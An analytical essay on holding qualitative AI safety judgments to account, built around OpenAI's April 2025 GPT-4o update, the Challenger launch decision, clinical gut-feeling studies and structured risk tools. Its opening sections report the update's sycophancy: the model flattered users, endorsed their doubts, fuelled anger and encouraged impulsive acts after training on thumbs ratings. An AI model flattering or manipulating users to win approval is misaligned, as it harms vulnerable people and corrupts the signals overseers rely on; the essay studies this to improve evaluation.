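# Making qualitative safety judgments accountable without turning them into metrics

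## What a qualitative safety judgment is and what holding it to account means

Whoever releases a powerful technology has to decide whether it is safe enough to release. Part of the evidence comes from tests that yield numbers, and the rest comes from people with long experience who use the technology, notice what seems wrong and form a view. A qualitative judgment is a conclusion that a person reaches by weighing reasons and impressions, without applying a formula to measurements. Doctors, auditors, editors and engineers make such judgments all the time, and their professions have developed ways for outsiders to check them. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also need such checks but have less practice with them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a qualitative judgment conflicts with favourable numbers.

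### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

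The company explained itself twice. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April, put the fault down to too much weight on short-term feedback and did not mention expert testers at all. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), from 2 May, went much further. It described four kinds of review that a new version goes through before launch:

- Offline evaluations, which are structured tests on stored sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
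- Safety evaluations, which could block a launch and dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a release.
- Small A/B tests, in which a limited number of users try the new version and the company looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they use it.
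- Expert testing, in which experienced model designers talk with the model at length. OpenAI's informal name for this is a "vibe check". The designers know the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, but they also go by taste.

OpenAI's offline evaluations looked generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. It therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' subjective flags alone, and it launched. OpenAI now calls that "the wrong call". It promised to treat faults of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Only the records of later launches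 can show whether it has kept that promise.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times in November 2025, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The company called the new version HH internally, and users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. A member of that team told the reporters that HH had seemed off because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language.

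### A number that stands in for something else

A metric is a number that people use as the standard for judging something. In this launch, the A/B results were used that way. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something harder to measure. OpenAI, for example, calls its offline evaluations a proxy for how useful a model is. Proxies are unavoidable, and a decent one is usually a good guide, but it misleads when something changes the proxy without changing what it stands in for.

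Among other changes, OpenAI had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B tests also counted thumbs ratings, so OpenAI graded the new version partly on a quantity it had just trained the model to raise. This is a textbook setting for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it.

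### Knowing without being able to say

The testers may have had grounds for saying "slightly off", even though the remark is vague and would carry little weight with a manager who has a chart. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) argued that people know some things they cannot put into words, which he called tacit knowing. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, even if her theory of it is completely wrong. Recognising a face and diagnosing a disease at the bedside work in a similar way. The expert attends to the whole and relies on many small clues, most of which she could not list.

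One of his examples is Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking about. A tester may similarly react to a model's manner over a long conversation, even when no single reply looks bad. We can only guess whether this happened with GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published the testers' notes.

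Polanyi thought that analysis could recover some of the clues an expert relies on, as motion studies do for a physical skill, and that it deepened understanding if the expert then went back to the whole. So it is reasonable to press a tester for examples. But in experiments he cited, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock, and learned to anticipate the shock but named the wrong syllables when questioned. A sound judgment can therefore come with a bad explanation, so a reviewer should treat a tester's weak reasons as only limited evidence against their judgment of the model.

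A hunch can still be wrong. Kahneman and Klein, psychologists from opposed schools of thought about intuition, agreed in their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that trust in an expert's intuition should depend on whether the environment is predictable enough to learn and whether the expert has had the chance to learn it. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so its testers had some practice. But OpenAI has not said whether anyone told them which of their earlier worries had proved correct, and people learn much less from practice without that feedback.

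### Three uses of measurement

People who worry about turning judgment into metrics tend to run together three activities, and only one of them deserves the worry.

An organisation can measure the thing that its experts are judging. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic, another AI developer, does this for sycophancy in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5.5. A system card sets out a model's tests and the developer's own conclusions about risk. Anthropic scores sycophancy from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. Over roughly 4,000 automated investigations per model, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. OpenAI took a similar step when it decided to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. Such a number gives the judge better evidence, but somebody still has to decide whether 1.60 is good enough, whether a gap of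 0.17 would matter to any user, and whether the model has some other fault that the audit does not cover.

A rule to launch every model that scores below 2 would replace the judgment with a score. So would a rule to have ten testers each mark the model out of ten and launch it if the average reaches seven. The second rule uses the experts' marks but discards what they noticed. If one tester saw the model congratulate somebody for giving up their medication, the others' high marks could outweigh her low one, and the model would still launch.

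In a survey for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), 82% of respondents had tested models by feel, using their own prompts and tasks, and 83% wanted tools that would make the practice more structured or automated. A tool can add structure without taking the verdict away from the person, for example by showing two models' answers side by side, but automating the verdict does take it away.

Finally, an organisation can measure how well its people judge, for instance by counting how often their warnings came true. That number describes their record, and they still make the judgments. To make judgment accountable without turning it into a metric, an organisation only has to avoid replacing judgment with numbers, and the other two uses of numbers help.

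### Someone who can ask

When an expert cannot give all her reasons, it is less clear what an outsider is entitled to demand. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is a particular person or body, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be informal, such as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them every time, but they have to be possible. Bovens does not think publishing information is enough, because nobody in particular may be scrutinising it.

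By that standard, OpenAI's account of 2 May disclosed a lot but provided little accountability. The company explained and justified what it had done, and it suffered bad publicity. But it wrote for the public at large and chose what to include. Its head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, took questions from the public on Reddit, but nobody there could require her to answer.

A more powerful forum became involved a year later. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, subpoenaed OpenAI. Goddard (2026), in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the subpoena demanded documents on subjects including "model sycophancy".

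How much such a forum can learn depends on what the company wrote down at the time. A decision is auditable if the people who made it left a record from which a competent person who was not involved can check how they reached it. An auditable decision may still escape accountability if no outsider has the right to open the company's file. Accountability is also possible without a record, since a minister may lose office over a decision that nobody documented.

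### Four checks on the GPT-4o decision

An outsider who gets to examine a judgment can check four things, although she cannot reproduce the expert's intuition. The GPT-4o launch shows how thoroughly she can check each one from a published account.

A process check compares how people made a decision with how their organisation says they make such decisions. The May account provides enough information to begin one. It names the four kinds of review and shows that the testers' unease was known before the launch, but it does not name the person who approved the release or give the threshold that the update had to meet. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) listed both among its open questions and also asked for any internal reports of sycophantic behaviour.

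The evidence also conflicts. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the concerns raised on Slack were left out of the formal test report. A dated record of what the testers said, and to whom, would settle the question.

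The reasoning check works better. An outsider checks whether the stated evidence supports the conclusion, and OpenAI said plainly that it launched the update because users liked it. That reason does not address the testers' objection. If a model flatters people, we would expect them to like it and come back, and we would also expect an experienced designer to find it a bit off. A sycophantic model would produce good A/B results, so those results could not count against the suspicion that this one was sycophantic. Anyone can work that out from the published account. It is harder to judge how strong the case for launching looked in April, because OpenAI gave neither the size of the A/B result nor the number of testers who objected.

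Checking consistency requires comparing this decision with others, to see whether the organisation treated similar cases alike and explained any difference. The May account provides almost nothing to compare. It omits what the testers thought of earlier updates and whether a remark like theirs had ever stopped one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide the most telling comparison. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had that fault. According to the reporters, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the gains in mathematics, science and coding that had come with it. That trade may have been defensible, but in its own account OpenAI described the restored version only as having "more balanced responses", so readers of that account would not know about the trade.

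An outcome check looks at whether later events bore the judgment out. Users complained at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within four days and then admitted the error. The longer-term evidence is less clear. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but those cases span months and several versions of the model, and HH was in general use for only a few days. Later events also partly supported the A/B test, because many people were fond of GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI removed the model in August 2025, brought it back after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Those users were defending versions other than HH, but their attachment suggests that the A/B test had measured something real and that OpenAI had misinterpreted the result.

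### Hindsight and false alarms

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post that borrows OpenAI's title, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's May account to a good report on a system outage. He thought the biggest mistake was letting the evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That reading is natural in hindsight, but if the launch had gone well, nobody outside the company would have heard that some testers found the model slightly off. OpenAI has not said how many other updates drew the same remark. If testers say it about every update, a manager can learn nothing from it, and we cannot tell from a single case whether they do.

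One study of family doctors looked at children whom the doctors had examined and judged not to be severely ill. According to *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family factors*, acting on a gut feeling that something was wrong could have caught two of the six serious cases that were missed, with 44 false alarms. That is 22 false alarms for each child caught, which seems acceptable when a false alarm leads to a second look and a missed case may be sepsis. Delaying a launch has different consequences, so a developer would have to argue separately for what rate of false alarms is acceptable.

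Other studies give less support to intuition. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of feverish children in an emergency department, found that a clinician's sense of alarm did not significantly predict serious bacterial infection, although a sense of reassurance helped to rule it out. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) followed more than 8,000 children with coughs and chest infections in England. Before recording what they would do, clinicians answered yes or no to whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. They answered yes for 1,706 children, about 20%. Only 78 children in the whole study were admitted to hospital within 30 days, so at least 95% of the children flagged were not admitted. After the researchers adjusted for the children's other symptoms and signs,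 gut feeling was not associated with admission.

The clinicians' own actions complicate that result. When they had the feeling, they prescribed antibiotics more often and referred more children to hospital. If some of that treatment worked, it prevented admissions that would have proved them right. The problem is worse for a blocked AI launch. If OpenAI had held HH back, the public would never have used it, and there would have been no complaints to confirm the testers' judgment. The company could still have tested the withheld version for the fault the testers suspected, if someone had written down what it was.

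## Choosing what to measure and what to leave to judgment

Once somebody has written down a tester's suspicion, the organisation has to choose between measuring it and relying on the tester's judgment. Decades of psychology research favour measuring, more strongly than most experts would like. But demanding numbers can also lead people to dismiss a well-founded worry, as happened the night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger.

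### The case for a formula

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a student will get good grades. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines the clinical method as one in which a person thinks the information over informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation, that gives everyone the same answer from the same facts. Meehl's 1954 book covered about twenty studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the mechanical method was at least as accurate.

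Both methods can use the same information, including human impressions such as an interviewer's rating. Meehl accepted that skilled people notice things, but he doubted that they were good at combining what they noticed.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. So clinicians did about as well or better in more than half of the studies. Even so, an organisation has little reason to rely on them when a formula is available and takes almost no effort to run. The gap remained for more experienced clinicians. Clinicians also did relatively worse when they had interview data, which should concern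 anyone who relies on vibe checks, because a vibe check is much like a long interview with a model.

This is likely because people weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, give too much weight to vivid details, and often never learn how their predictions turned out. A formula also makes accountability easier, because an outsider can rerun it on old cases and count its errors.

This evidence has two limits. Scoring the predictions required many similar cases and a recognisable outcome, and a company that launches a few models a year has few of either. A formula also accounts only for what somebody put into it. In Meehl's example, a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on his usual evening, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The testers' unease about GPT-4o may likewise have reflected something the measurements missed, since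 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. But people who are free to overrule a formula tend to see exceptions too often. Some professions therefore use structured professional judgment, in which experts must consider a fixed list of factors but still decide the final rating themselves.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, tried to persuade NASA to postpone the next morning's launch. Each booster was a stack of segments, with a pair of rubber-like O-rings at each joint to keep the hot gas in. Forecasters expected an overnight low of 18°F (−8°C), and Thiokol calculated that the rings would be at 27 to 29°F at launch. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, they had been at about 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had inspected the hardware from that flight and found that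 gas had blown past the first ring in two joints and turned the grease behind it black. He feared that colder, harder rings would seal too slowly.

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, that when he was asked on the call to quantify his concern, he said he could not, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". He had been trying since October to get more data on how well a cold O-ring springs back. In a later account, *Telecon Meeting*, he recalled that NASA asked him several times to quantify his concern, and that his general manager gave him a scolding look when he admitted how little data he had.

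Someone on the line objected that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not seem to explain the problem. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more soot. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers then left the call for a planned five minutes, which became about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives made the final decision, without the engineers, to recommend launching. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

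The managers had two precise figures, but neither addressed Boisjoly's doubt that the ring would move into place in time. A small-scale test had shown no leak at 30°F, but according to Boisjoly the test piece was a solid block of metal that did not flex as the real joint did. The managers also noted that a ring could lose about three times as much material as the cold flight had burned away and still seal, but that figure measured only how much erosion a ring could survive.

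The request for proof also reversed the usual burden. Contractors normally had to show NASA that they were ready to fly, but Lund testified that on that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that the engineer could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them held. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, judged the engineers' data inconclusive. Boisjoly thought that under NASA's own rules this judgment should have been enough to stop the launch.

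### Was the missing number really missing?

After years in the archives, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the Commission's account of the Challenger launch, in which managers knowingly took a gamble. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) explains that managers and engineers had together judged the O-ring damage acceptable on one flight after another. Their first decision to accept it set a numerical standard, and each safe return became a precedent for accepting a little more, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the launch had themselves written the earlier risk assessments. In her view, the disaster came from people following their organisation's rules. Her 1996 book on the launch adds that those rules gave little weight to arguments from observation without supporting figures.

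Vaughan also noticed a bias in the evidence. Fifteen working engineers joined the call, but the Commission heard public testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. That makes the night look more like a clear contest between engineers and managers than it probably was. Boisjoly had a different objection to her account, saying, "You make us sound like puppets."

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, who writes about chart design, argued that the engineers had the evidence but failed to show it. Only one of their 13 charts set temperature beside damage. He thought that a single plot of damage against temperature, including the flights with no damage, would have stopped the launch. The full record does look alarming, since all four flights with rings at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

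Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, who had an obvious stake, reply that the engineers did not have the launch temperatures for all those flights, though they had tried to get them. They add that Tufte's plot mixes air temperatures with ring temperatures and shows the wrong kind of damage. The forecast was also more than 20 degrees colder than any previous flight, so even a perfect plot would have left NASA guessing how far the trend continued.

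Robison and his co-authors have the better argument about that evening, when the engineers had less than an hour to prepare their charts. But Tufte's complaint applies to the two organisations, which had a year after the cold flight to collect the temperatures and test cold rings thoroughly. Boisjoly's concern was measurable, but on the night of the call the engineers had only preliminary figures for how well cold rings spring back. Asking for a number helps when there is time to get one, but it does harm when the people in charge treat the lack of a number as evidence of safety.

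### Testing a gut feeling

An organisation can also test an impression without asking the expert to quantify or explain it. *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, BMJ, 2012), the study behind the 44 false alarms mentioned earlier, did this with family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders. It analysed 3,890 children and young people up to 16 who had come in with an acute illness. At the end of each consultation, before any further test results arrived, the doctor separately recorded whether the history and examination pointed to a serious illness and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even without knowing why. A panel that could not see these answers later identified 21 patients who had been admitted to hospital for at least a day with a serious infection.

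| | All children | Children whom the doctor had assessed as not seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| Number of children | 3,890 | 3,369 |
| Serious infections | 21 | 6 |
| Serious infections with a gut feeling | 13 | 2 |
| False alarms | 107 | 44 |
| Sensitivity | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 22.4 | 25.5 |

Sensitivity is the share of seriously ill children about whom the doctor had the feeling, and specificity is the share of the other children about whom the doctor did not have it. The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, compares how often the feeling occurs in the two groups.

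We can use the ratio to work out how much a hunch should change a doctor's mind. Of the 3,369 children whose examination was reassuring, six had a serious infection, so the odds were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. If the doctor has a gut feeling that something is wrong, we multiply those odds by 25.5, which gives about 1 to 22. The probability of a serious infection rises from 0.2% to 4.4%. Most children who trigger the feeling still have no serious infection, so Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and careful instructions to the parents about what to watch for, rather than immediate treatment for every child.

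The figure of 25.5 is based on only two sick children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82. Doctors also referred children more often when they had the feeling, and the extra hospital tests may have found infections that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reported much weaker results for feverish children in an emergency department, especially when the feeling came from junior doctors. In Flanders, junior doctors had the feeling more often than senior ones, but it was about as informative in both groups. A likelihood ratio therefore applies only to the kinds of doctors and patients studied, and a hospital that wanted to rely on one would have to measure its own.

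The researchers also identified some of the clues behind the feeling. The odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times higher when parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones. Convulsions and a child who did not laugh also made it more likely. Although the statistical models accounted for only about a third of the variation, the researchers could still measure how often the feeling was right.

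An AI developer could copy the design. Testers would record whether a model worried them before they saw any scores, and a separate group, unaware of the testers' answers, would later decide whether the model had a serious fault. Collecting 21 faulty models from public launches alone would take years. The developer could reach that number sooner by including unreleased versions and models in which colleagues had planted faults.

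### When people have a stake in the number

The Flemish doctors gained nothing by ticking one box or the other. If a clinic had paid them for a low rate of false alarms, they would have had a reason to keep quiet about their weaker hunches. Goodhart's law, which the thumbs ratings for GPT-4o illustrated, covers such cases. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, stated it in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Suppose the money supply has tracked spending for years, and a central bank starts to steer by it. Banks and their customers may then change their behaviour, and the money supply can stop tracking spending even if nobody cheats.

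The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the 1970s that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. This is now known as Campbell's law. One of his examples came from Texarkana, where schools paid outside contractors according to their pupils' gains on achievement tests. The contractors taught the answers to questions from the test, so the scores stopped measuring what the pupils had learned, and the pupils lost teaching time.

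Both laws depend on how people use a number, so the same measurement can be good evidence but a bad target. If a developer trains its next model to lower the model's sycophancy score, or ties a team's bonus to that score, the score becomes less informative and the developer needs a test the team has not seen.

Organisations often adopt numerical rules in spite of this. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them, because they can then attribute a decision to a rule instead of their own judgment. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit analysis steadily more formal while rival agencies, railways and power companies were attacking its projects. French state engineers, who belonged to a secure and respected elite, could calculate too, but kept more room for discretion.

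If Porter is right, demands for accountability will push AI developers towards metrics whether or not the metrics are good. A manager who blocks a model because two testers felt uneasy has to defend their judgment as well as her own, whereas if she launches one because of an A/B test, she can show critics the results. Rules do have an advantage for outsiders, because a powerful organisation will find it harder to bend a fixed limit in its favour than a promise to use good sense.

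### Numerical limits on the risk from AI

That advantage is a large part of the case for quantitative risk thresholds, which limit how likely and how severe a harm the decision-maker will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines their use for the most capable general-purpose systems. Other industries already use such thresholds. US aviation guidance allows a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing. The UK's nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, a threshold might cap how much a model may increase the probability that criminals use it to cause a given amount of economic damage.

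Developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as give useful help to a person trying to obtain a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test, but a capability threshold alone does not show how much risk the developer is accepting. A risk threshold makes that amount explicit and puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on the same scale, so a company can see whether it is stricter about one than the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, similarly proposed that developers set a numerical risk tolerance and translate it into paired limits, so that once a model reaches a certain measured capability, its safeguards must reach a certain measured strength.

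The main reply is that nobody can yet estimate these probabilities well, which Koessler and colleagues accept. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence about who might misuse them. The Flemish researchers had thousands of cases and an agreed outcome, and their confidence interval still spanned a factor of ten. There is no comparable series of cases for AI-assisted biological attacks.

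Thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Because the estimates are so uncertain, a company can reach the figure it wants with what Koessler and colleagues call "an added veneer of plausibility". In an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If NASA had set a limit of 1 in 10,000, the shuttle would have met it on the managers' estimate but exceeded it by a factor of about 100 on the engineers'.

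As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and asking each about a single step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. That makes it harder for one person to steer the total, but it doesn't make the total precise. Suppose a company multiplies five estimates, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If all five err in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 243. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, but the typical error is still about twelvefold.

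For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They would use them mainly to help set capability thresholds. Crossing a risk threshold could also oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more thorough tests. The Flemish researchers similarly wanted doctors to treat a gut feeling as a reason to look harder.

### Deciding what to quantify

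A decision can rest mostly on a number when four conditions hold: similar cases recur, results arrive quickly, people agree on which outcomes are good or bad, and nobody gains by gaming the number. The springiness of a cold O-ring meets all four. Engineers can test dozens of rings in a laboratory and see within minutes whether each one keeps contact with the metal. If Thiokol had completed such tests in the autumn of 1985, Boisjoly would not have needed to persuade anyone that his photographs mattered.

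Sycophancy meets the first two conditions, since a developer can run thousands of conversations overnight. But people disagree about when kindness becomes flattery, and the developer benefits from a good score. It therefore makes sense to measure sycophancy, keep part of the test away from the team that trains the model, and leave the launch decision to someone who has also read the conversations. Even if everyone is honest, the score can stop being useful because the evaluation becomes saturated, meaning that every model does too well for it to distinguish between them.

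The probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe fails nearly all the criteria for measurement. Experts can still estimate it, and a stated range is easier to challenge than the word "low". But the estimate is still an opinion, so readers need the expert's name and reasons beside it.

When a tester says a model felt slightly off, her colleagues cannot quantify the remark at first, because nobody knows yet what would confirm it. If she can point to the conversations that bothered her, they can try a few hundred similar ones and count how often the fault appears. Until then, the lack of a number is not evidence that the model is safe.

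## Fixing the question, the standard and the words in advance

Suppose a developer launches a model and then explains that its testers' worries were not serious enough to stop the launch. If the developer decided what counts as "serious" only after hearing the worries, outsiders learn little from the explanation, because the developer could have drawn the line just above whatever the testers reported. This can happen without dishonesty, because when people badly want to launch, any requirement the model would fail starts to look unreasonable. In Vaughan's account of the shuttle, NASA and Thiokol moved their line in good faith, one flight at a time.

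Researchers guard against this by preregistering a study, which means filing the question, the method and the planned analysis before collecting any data. Hardwicke, Schiavone and colleagues (2024) preregistered an experiment on the words that scientific reviewers use, reported in *An empirical appraisal of eLife’s assessment vocabulary*. They planned for 300 participants and report that they accidentally recruited 301. One extra person hardly matters, but readers can see the slip because they can compare the paper with the plan.

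A developer can fix in advance the question its experts will answer, the standard they will apply and the words they will use to report. It can still change these later, as Anthropic has done with the wording of some thresholds in its safety policy. Outsiders can assess such a change if the old wording remains available and the company dates and explains the new one. A standard is much harder to assess if the company first publishes it when announcing that the model has met it.

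### Twenty factors and no total

Psychiatrists and psychologists who assess violent offenders have used fixed questions since the 1990s. Their best-known tool for structured professional judgment is the HCR-20 (Historical-Clinical-Risk Management-20). Clinicians use it to judge how likely a prisoner or patient is to become violent and what would help prevent it. The current edition, Version 3, came out in 2013 and has seven steps.

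The clinician first gathers information, mostly from files and interviews. She then rates each of twenty risk factors as present, partly present or absent. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* lists all twenty. Ten concern the person's past, including earlier violence, employment, substance use and traumatic experiences. Five concern the last six months, including violent thoughts and how much insight the person has. The other five concern the next six months, including housing, personal support and stress. The list is the same for everyone, so even a clinician with one vivid detail in mind has to consider the other nineteen factors.

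Next she rates how relevant each factor is to this person. Two men may both drink heavily, but drinking matters far more for one who has attacked people only when drunk than for one who has done so only when sober. She then writes a formulation, a short explanation of why this person has been violent and what might make him violent again. She uses the formulation to develop scenarios of future violence and a plan for managing the risk.

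She records her final ratings on the Mental Health, Law, and Policy Institute's *HCR V3 Rating Sheet* (2013), ticking low, moderate or high for each of future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence. She also signs the sheet and enters a date for reassessment. The heading for future violence includes "Case Prioritization", so a "high" there also means that the case needs attention soon.

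The clinician does not add up the factors to get these ratings, and according to *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version*, the tool has no cut-off points. A patient with only a few risk factors can still be high risk if he has bought a knife and named the neighbour he means to kill. An outsider who disagrees with the rating can check each factor against the records and judge whether the formulation supports the conclusion. If the clinician had only interviewed the man and written "high", the outsider would have to rely on her reputation.

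### Who earned the accuracy?

Clinicians who use the HCR-20 agree with one another reasonably well, though not on everything. *Risk factors for violence among female forensic inpatients with schizophrenia* cites a study of the German Version 3 in which reliability between raters had a median of 0.65 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Researchers often express predictive accuracy as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who later became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Prediction of Violence, Suicide Behaviors and Suicide Ideation* gives AUCs of 0.69 to 0.77 for the Spanish Version 2.

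Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have found that the HCR-20 predicts violence about as well as actuarial tools, which use the mechanical method. In 2010 Yang, Wong and Coid pooled 28 reports covering nine tools of both kinds and found that all nine were moderately accurate and predicted violence about equally well. In 2012 Fazel and colleagues pooled 73 samples with 24,827 people. In a typical sample, 41% of the people a tool had classed as higher risk went on to offend violently, and 91% of those classed as lower risk did not. Simon Fraser University's *HCR-20 (Version 3)* cites meta-analytic evidence that the HCR-20 does as well as other approaches or better, but the tool's developers are based at that university.

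Given Meehl's findings, matching the formulas is a good result for a method that leaves the verdict to a person, but the person's judgment may not be the reason for it. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20*, a review of 206 papers, includes 191 studies of Version 2, and 176 of them (92%) relied on scores that the researchers got by adding up the items. So most of the evidence shows that the twenty factors predict violence when they are added up, which the clinician is not supposed to do. There is much less evidence about how well her final judgment predicts it.

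One could reasonably keep the sum and drop the judgment. The psychologists who developed the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a leading actuarial tool, argued in 1998 that formulas should replace clinical judgment altogether. Supporters of structured judgment answer that a hospital wants to prevent violence as well as predict it, and that staff can't work out what to do from a total of 27 out of 40. The point is fair, but they have little evidence that their own method does better. None of the 21 studies of Version 3 in the review examined the steps for scenarios or management plans. Palo Alto University's *Do Risk Formulations Differ Depending on which Version of the HCR-20* summarises a 2018 study that concluded clinicians' formulations were better under Version 3 than under Version 2 but still needed improvement.

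The structure helps accountability even if the final judgment adds no accuracy, because it gives an outsider twenty smaller claims to check. A developer that also wants accuracy should record both the sum and the judgment, and track which is more accurate over time.

### Evidence in one column, reasons in the other

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a new drug may go on sale, using a standard that Congress fixed in law before the application arrived. The drug must be safe and effective for its intended use. Since every drug can cause harm, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks. In 2012 Congress also told the agency to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but did not change the criteria for approval.

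The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes a single table in which reviewers record their assessment. Its four rows cover the condition that the drug treats, the treatments that patients already have, the benefits, and the risks and how to manage them. In each row, reviewers put the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. At the bottom, they write an overall conclusion based on all four rows.

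Numbers such as effect sizes and confidence intervals belong in the evidence column, but the FDA calls the framework a "structured, qualitative approach". A single score would need a weight for each consideration, and the FDA thinks the importance of each depends on the details of the application. The agency is likely to tolerate a serious risk more readily when patients have no other treatment, and less readily when the drug is a preventive medicine for healthy people. It may also accept more uncertainty about a drug for a serious rare disease, because there are too few patients for a large trial. A formula could include all these adjustments, but whoever chose the weights would have to make the same judgments, and readers would find them harder to see.

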